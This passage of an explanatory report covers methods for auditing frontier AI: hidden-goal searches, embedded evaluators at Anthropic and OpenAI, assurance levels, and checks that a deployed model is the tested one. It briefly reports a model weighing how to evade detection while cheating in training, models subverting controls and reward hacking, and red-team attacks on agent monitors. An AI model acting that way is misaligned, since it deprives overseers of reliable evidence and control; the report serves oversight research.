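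Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that current ones give vague answers and make things up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle whose confidence scores are accurate on average can still be confidently wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had learned to keep a word secret. Oracles trained on the same models they were investigating developed a blind spot for that word.

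*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a related method in May. One model describes internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, as a check on the description's accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the method indicated that Claude Mythos Preview had been considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that auditing agents with this tool identified hidden motivations in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the baselines, so most attempts still failed even with the tool.

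Other recent results are more encouraging, and show that access to a model's weights is more valuable than the first AuditBench results suggested. In April 2026, *Introspection Adapters* described a small addition to the weights, trained to make the model report behaviours it has learned. This addition outperformed all the other methods on AuditBench, where tools that do not need the weights had performed best two months earlier. In October, *Telling FIBS* found that more complex probes were highly effective in a setting where earlier researchers had found probes ineffective. But developers could train their models to satisfy a known probe, as Seth and Sankarapu admit, so an evaluator would have to keep some methods secret or change them regularly.

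### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors looked for a hidden goal and failed to find one, this would provide "some assurance". Defenders of behavioural tests similarly argue that good tests, combined with a safety case, can show that a problem is improbable, and that regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept such evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand failures in aircraft and medical devices much better than anyone understands how advanced AI might fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which those products operate.

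The formula for updating the odds shows how much assurance a search provides. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden goal, and the search never raises a false alarm:

| Share of hidden goals the search would find | Probability of a hidden goal if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 22% (average for AuditBench's hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 58% (best tool in the first AuditBench results) | 4.5% |
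| 95% | 0.6% |

Even a mediocre search is therefore somewhat useful, and the table applies to both behavioural tests and interpretability. But it is hard to know which row applies, because the detection rates come from implanted goals, and a real hidden goal might be much harder to find. The starting figure of 10% is also an assumption.

Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each find 58% of hidden goals would together miss about 18%. But if one kind of question fails to reveal a model's goal once, it may fail every time, and repeating the search would then add nothing. Combining different methods, such as questioning the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity, makes it less likely that they all miss the same goal.

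In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence in this way to argue that its model had no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. It relied on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, its own tests, and evidence that the model could not undermine those tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique from June, argues that Anthropic's reassurance about a later model sometimes goes further than the evidence. Its objections include the model's awareness of being tested and the use of very similar models as judges. Later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

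## Outside auditors inside frontier AI companies

Searches for hidden goals examine a model, but a developer's argument that its model is safe also depends on facts about the company, such as how it trains its models and whether its staff would notice sabotage. Since October 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI to check such facts. The companies decide whom to admit and how much to show them, and can have evidence removed from what the evaluators publish.

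### Why auditors would examine the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and some of the worst failures could happen then. One example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and now has a team inside OpenAI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still sound, because testing a finished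 model does not show what its developer does with unfinished ones.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the company:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system, while a version customised for one client has weaker safeguards.
- Staff later relax a filter or give the model a new tool.
- Safe parts combine badly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software links many of its actions together.
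- The public service is secure, but the model's weights are not, and thieves could run a stolen copy without any safeguards.

Auditors would study the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company can't explain how it used its chips, it may not know what its staff are doing or may be hiding something.

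An audit of the company can also stay useful for longer than a test of a model. A test of version 4 provides little evidence about version 5, but evidence that a developer follows its own release procedure gives a buyer some reason to expect the same care with version 5.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify. Six of the paper's 48 authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluators that have since agreed to place staff inside AI companies. These organisations stand to gain from more auditing, although the proposal would impose stricter rules on them.

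| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, safety cases, samples of training records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
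| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, read records of its decisions and ask staff whether people follow the written policy. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favorable test results.

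But AAL-2 auditors examine only samples. Suppose one in 20 of a company's internal AI deployments has no monitoring. An auditor who checks 20 deployments at random has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of missing all the unmonitored ones. If the company picks the 20, that chance could be 100%. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors at this level have to assume the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them.

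AAL-3 removes most of that assumption. Auditors can look wherever they like, and they watch major decisions as the company makes them. The company also accounts for its computing power in enough detail to show that it has not trained a large model in secret. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be actively trying to cheat. It adds rewards for whistleblowers and tests for chip tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

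They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires cryptographic records that link training runs to the computing power they used, and automated systems that detect undisclosed changes to a model. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can prove what it has been running. They thought that with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

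At every level, how long a finding stays valid depends on what it covers. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors would review them once or twice a year. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track settings that can change from day to day. Findings would lapse after a material change, but there is no agreed threshold yet for what counts as material.

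### METR's six staff at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has six staff at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given METR "employee-like access" to internal tools and systems, on roughly the same terms as its own risk assessment team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with others.

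METR runs on donations, though AI companies have provided it with access to their models and credit for using them.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, the first in October 2025. METR also reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Giving an outsider access to the monitoring had a concrete benefit here, since a tester without it could hardly have found them.

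On November 5, METR published two results, from what it calls a high-access assessment, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Some researchers fear that AI which builds better AI could develop faster than people can make it safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But METR did not simply endorse Anthropic's conclusions, as it also thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covers, and METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the meantime.

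The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is more current but shows how little of the evidence may reach the public. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. School districts received no such warning about the edits to the report on Evolv's scanner.

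Readers of METR's assessment must rely on METR's word about these risks instead of Anthropic's, because they can't repeat the analysis. A second expert might have reached a different conclusion, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The amount of information withheld from readers varies among audits with deeper access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it leaves out no important information except where it says so. But the pilot covered a different subject, the risk that AI agents inside these companies escape control.

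### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for several of them.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers |
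| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Versions of the model from that run, with samples of its training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to score well) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
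| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

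The assessors write their own reports, with restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company delay publication of true but embarrassing information.

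Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about models that outsiders can't examine any other way. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is at least a step removed from the managers responsible for the models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but a buyer still needs to know that the flaw existed.

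In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx says interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. Employees may keep quiet if the company has to be involved first.

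OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. However, a related standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, and Transluce plans to use it to document the terms it worked under.

None of the four is likely to have much to publish yet. The closest thing to a result predates the agreements. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The attacks uncovered new vulnerabilities, as the earlier exercise at Anthropic had.

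### How much assurance the arrangements provide

The following placements of these arrangements on the AAL scale are this report's interpretation, not ratings by the companies or evaluators.

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. Its access to internal tools and data probably exceeds what that level requires, and METR has reviewed the company's reports for a year. It also meets one condition for AAL-3, because its funding comes from donors rather than from Anthropic. But the closer access began only in October, and METR has published nothing comparable to the continuous record of computing use that AAL-3 requires. AAL-3 also requires an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

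Apollo Research's pilot has the duration and kinds of access expected at AAL-2, but it covers only one type of risk. Even a good result, meaning no sign of models subverting their controls, would not show whether OpenAI protects its weights from theft. Transluce's six weeks of work and METR's study of a single training run look more like AAL-1 in scope, although both involve records that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see.

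Goodfire's work may not be an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from checking the company's claims for outsiders.

### Voluntary deadlines and binding rules

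Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit these evaluators. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but the accord is voluntary and initially set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since accepted deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

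The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and have no findings a year later. The deadline probably changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators at work. It matters more for the other four if they don't have similar arrangements yet.

State law is binding but requires less. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor, but they must follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises an outside assessment can be penalized for skipping it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the stronger measures Congress is considering.

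| Measure | What it would mean for outside checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies hire external auditors | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish how they use third-party assessments | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's law | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | New federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Pending |
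| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among recent laws that make evaluation a core part of governing frontier AI. Of the measures in the table, the SAFE AI Act would most change the position of embedded evaluators, because a company could not simply ask a government evaluator to leave.

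### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

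Gyges is right about authority, but the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far. METR has published security weaknesses at both companies and questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. These findings were uncomfortable but probably not damaging enough to endanger METR's access. It is still unknown what METR would publish, or Anthropic would redact, if a finding threatened the release of an important model.

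Most proposals for independent auditing focus on money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit and to receive pay that doesn't depend on the result. They say this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect an unfavourable report to lose it the next contract. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and for AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

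There is still a good case for company-paid audits. Developers create the need for these checks and can easily afford them. At $1 million each, one AAL-2 audit for every signatory of the accord would cost about $6 million. Charities may also lose interest, or may prefer to fund work on the most dramatic risks and neglect errors that affect ordinary customers. In finance, rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest limit the damage when companies pay their auditors. Auditors also still depend on companies that don't pay them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and METR runs on donations, yet both need the companies' permission to do their work.

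The usual financial safeguards may also be hard to apply. In other fields, auditors often consider their independence threatened if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. To stay under the limit, it would need other clients, such as smaller AI developers or companies in other industries.

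The Federation of American Scientists proposes to separate auditors from developers more completely. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards and oversees their work. Developers would pay the clearinghouse an opt-in fee, and it would assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could then neither choose a lenient auditor nor punish a strict one by withholding future work. The proposal uses private auditors under federal oversight partly out of concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

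The clearinghouse's weak point is its opt-in fee, because a developer with something to hide could stay out unless a law or its customers made participation necessary. Large buyers could help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with particularly strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. The clearinghouse would also need a rule on access, because even a neutral auditor learns little if the developer decides what to show it.

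### Accreditation and the supply of auditors

Anyone can currently call themselves an auditor of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The new body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In financial auditing, companies and their boards still choose and pay their auditors, so this model would interfere less than the clearinghouse.

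Accreditation works only if auditors have a reliable method to follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to know. An accredited auditor would have as much trouble as anyone else ruling out a hidden goal. The group's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a rule that is too narrow. The accord could fail in the same way if companies choose what their auditors examine and then advertise that they have been audited.

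Developers are also working on standards through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Brundage and colleagues find that these standards largely cover the same kinds of risk as their own proposal. Developers know their systems best, so auditors have good reason to consider their advice. But a company that helps write the criteria can make them easier to meet, as Evolv did with the test of its scanner.

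The most immediate shortage is people. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its team at Anthropic has only six members, and so does Apollo Research's team at OpenAI. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let experts with such conflicts do narrow technical work under a lead auditor if they disclose their holdings. Large firms could supply more staff and subcontract the specialist work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, so it would benefit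 from demand for such expertise.

Relying on a few evaluators also creates a security risk. An organisation with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers, and its staff might carry information from one company to another. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Both incidents came before METR's staff moved into Anthropic, where they have access to far more information.

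## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was tested

Most buyers send requests to an AI model over the internet and receive answers, so unlike evaluators inside the AI company, they can't see which version they are using. The provider can change the model's weights, standing instructions, filters or numerical precision without notice. An audit report may then still be accurate for the version tested but no longer describe the product in use.

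### How often services change

Some changes to a deployed model are accidents. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, report that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Three times that year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update.

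An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. It detected about 2.2 likely changes per service per year at Fireworks, a company that hosts models, and 0.8 at Chutes, another host. If changes occur at random at these rates, about 89% of services at Fireworks and 55% at Chutes would change at least once in the year after an audit.

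Other changes look like fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. In 11 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. The test wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services in a controlled trial, so false alarms can't explain most of these results. But in two of the 11 cases, the apparent substitute was larger than the advertised model, which is unlikely to have saved the reseller money.

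Confirming a model's identity does not guarantee that it will perform as it did in testing. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly through Google's official service and about 37% through each of three resellers. Yet the same identity test had recognized all three resellers' models as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause of the gap.

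### Comparing the answers

A buyer can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat this as a hypothesis test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. One version, called model equality testing, works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy.
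2. A formula measures how far the two sets of answers differ.
3. The auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference again, repeating this many times.
4. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of test on deliberately substituted models. Quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision so that they are cheaper to run, were the hardest to detect.

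| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on writing style | Different models (about 98% correct), different sizes of one model (about 80%) | Quantized copies (about 50%, no better than guessing) |
| Asking the model what it is | A different model family | Size and precision, or an instruction to give a false name |
| Model equality testing | Some quantized copies of large models | Quantized copies of small models, or a copy that answers only 20% of requests |
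| Benchmark scores | Much weaker models | Quantized copies, or a provider that recognises the questions |
| Probabilities the model assigns to words | Very small changes | Anything, if the provider does not disclose the probabilities |

The last and cheapest method comes from the 2025 monitoring study, which sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. This could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, disclosed these probabilities.

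Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only the text of the answers. Their test asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models have different favourites. The auditor first puts five such questions to a trusted service 1,000 times each and stores the results. To test another service, the auditor asks each question 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test gives p, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were the same. A formula then combines the five values:

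T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)] over the five questions

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The formula gives most weight to the questions that best separate the models. If four questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p is 0.005, so the four uninformative questions do not hide the difference. For the four current models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

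Miao and colleagues found that the test often raised an alarm when they kept the same model but changed its instructions or settings, so an alarm does not prove that the provider switched models. With DeepSeek Flash, the test raised an alarm at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. This is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know which model is running, but it is useful to a buyer whose audit covered particular instructions. The detection rates come from swaps between different models, so they do not show how well the test detects quantized copies of the same model.

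All these tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any other requests. A dishonest provider could recognise test requests, which is easy when the same question arrives 50 times, and send only those to the right model.

### Running the audit in secure hardware

Some processors can run software in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link a test result to a model and then to a live service. The method relies on hashes, short strings calculated from files. If any part of a file changes, its hash changes too.

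1. The processor starts an enclave from published software and signs a hash of that software with a key that never leaves the chip. The developer and the auditor check the signature.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. A public log stores the statement.
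4. For live use, another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the log. It signs each answer together with the request, the model's hash and the audit score.

This would let an organisation like MLCommons test a developer's private model while keeping its own prompts secret. But the prototype was slow, running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at 1.8 tokens (word pieces) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It also cost about 48 times as much to run, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues report a ratio of 21.7, but that matches their price for a standard processor without an enclave.

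Most of this slowdown came from using standard processors. Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, whose built-in secure mode reduced output by only 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper, this technology could not spread a model across several graphics processors, which the largest models require.

To fit the enclave's memory, the prototype also used a quantized model. It scored 51% on a general knowledge test, while the full-precision version scored 59%. Other differences in the set-up caused part of that gap. The protocol can certify that a quantized model came from a particular original, but this doesn't show that an audit of one applies to the other.

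The buyer no longer has to take the provider's word for which model is running, but must trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave software. Researchers have broken into enclaves before. The signature also doesn't improve the test, so a score from a poor benchmark would be authentic but uninformative.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then expresses the model's calculations as equations. Most are long sums, which are checked in rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the provider has to give a consistent reply, which halves the remaining problem. A sum of a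 billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false result has almost no chance of passing them all. For functions that are not sums, the provider proves that every pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is expensive:

| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens |
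| DeepProve | 124 to 270 million | 86 to 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |

*DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. The estimate assumes a new proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The figure for Attestable comes from its vendor. If it holds up in ordinary use, proofs are already fast enough for a chatbot, but Xia and colleagues warn that the systems' results are not directly comparable. Training takes much longer to prove than to run. One step of a limited form of fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) takes two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

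Some researchers make proofs faster to produce by checking only part of the calculation each time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking values along a path through the network instead of checking every operation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while this method took a few milliseconds.

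Proofs can also support an audit directly. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the developer can't swap in a better model after seeing them. The developer then proves the model's score, which took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text. The score measures how well the model meets its training objective, so an auditor would need to adapt the method to test safety.

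With any of these proofs, the buyer still has to trust the cryptography and the software that translates the model into equations. The buyer also needs the auditor to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model it tested.

### Recording the work and checking a sample

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines secure hardware with spot checks in a system called AFTUNE, which covers both fine-tuning and everyday use. The model runs at nearly full speed on ordinary hardware, while the provider saves intermediate results and sends the customer their hashes. The provider must send the hashes before it learns which parts of the calculation will be checked. The customer picks those parts at random, and a secure enclave repeats them.

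On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording made answers 4% to 15% slower, and checking one request took 6 to 27 seconds. Recording slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36% and required 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples.

Spot checks are more likely to catch a provider that cheats often than one that cheats rarely. If a provider used a cheaper model for one request in ten, a customer who checked 50 random requests would have a 99.5% chance of catching it. If it did so for one request in 1,000, the chance would be only 5%. Jin and colleagues find a similar pattern for fine-tuning. They calculate that checking 5% of the work would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider secretly altered 10% of the model's parameters in a single step, checking half the work would have only a 50% to 75% chance of catching it.

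The recalculated results also never match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. At the 16-bit precision common in AI services, a check that allows for these rounding differences could miss deliberate tampering with answers. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking live answers, which would make many services more expensive to run.

### What a report, a fingerprint and a live service prove

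Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. An auditor sent the chatbot 300 risky questions and found no harmful answers. By the rule of three, this result supports a harmful-answer rate below 1% for such questions. The hospital has the audit report, a hash of the tested weights signed by the auditor, and access to the live service.

The signature proves that the auditor issued the hash, but the hospital can't compare it with the live model, because it never receives the weights. If the model were downloadable, the hospital could calculate the hash itself and run the model on its own computers. With a remote service, it needs one of the methods above:

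| Question | Report, hash and service only | With regular output tests | With a service that signs its answers in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor issue this hash? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the service run the tested weights? | Unknown | A different model would probably show up | Yes, if the hospital trusts the chip |
| Are the instructions and filters the same? | Unknown | Many changes would show up, but not their cause | Only if the signed hashes cover them |
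| Do patients get the same model as the testers? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for every signed answer |
| Is the advice safe for this hospital's patients? | Only as far as the 300 questions resemble theirs | The same | The same |

Output tests would be the cheapest addition. On the day of the audit, the auditor could store the chatbot's answers to Miao and colleagues' five questions. The hospital could then repeat the 250 requests every week for about $2.50 a year, at the highest price they found. With a 5% significance threshold, it would get two or three false alarms a year if the model never changed. If it repeated the test after each alarm and acted only when the repeat also raised an alarm, it would act on a false alarm about once every eight years.

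### Keeping the evidence current

Version notices tell buyers only about changes the provider knows of and chooses to announce. Anthropic's faults in 2025 would not have triggered a notice. Testing a model's outputs can catch some unannounced changes, and a 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues describes a way to do this at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable tests. The method needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so even a slight change to the model can change which word is more likely.

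To find out whether a change has made the chatbot less safe, the hospital needs a regression test, which repeats the same safety questions after every change. Rerunning the 300 questions from the original audit would probably reveal frequent harms but could easily miss rare ones, as the audit itself could.

A tamper-evident log records the history of model versions and tests. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Anyone who has kept a recent hash can detect the alteration, but can't detect an entry that was false from the start or a model change that nobody recorded.

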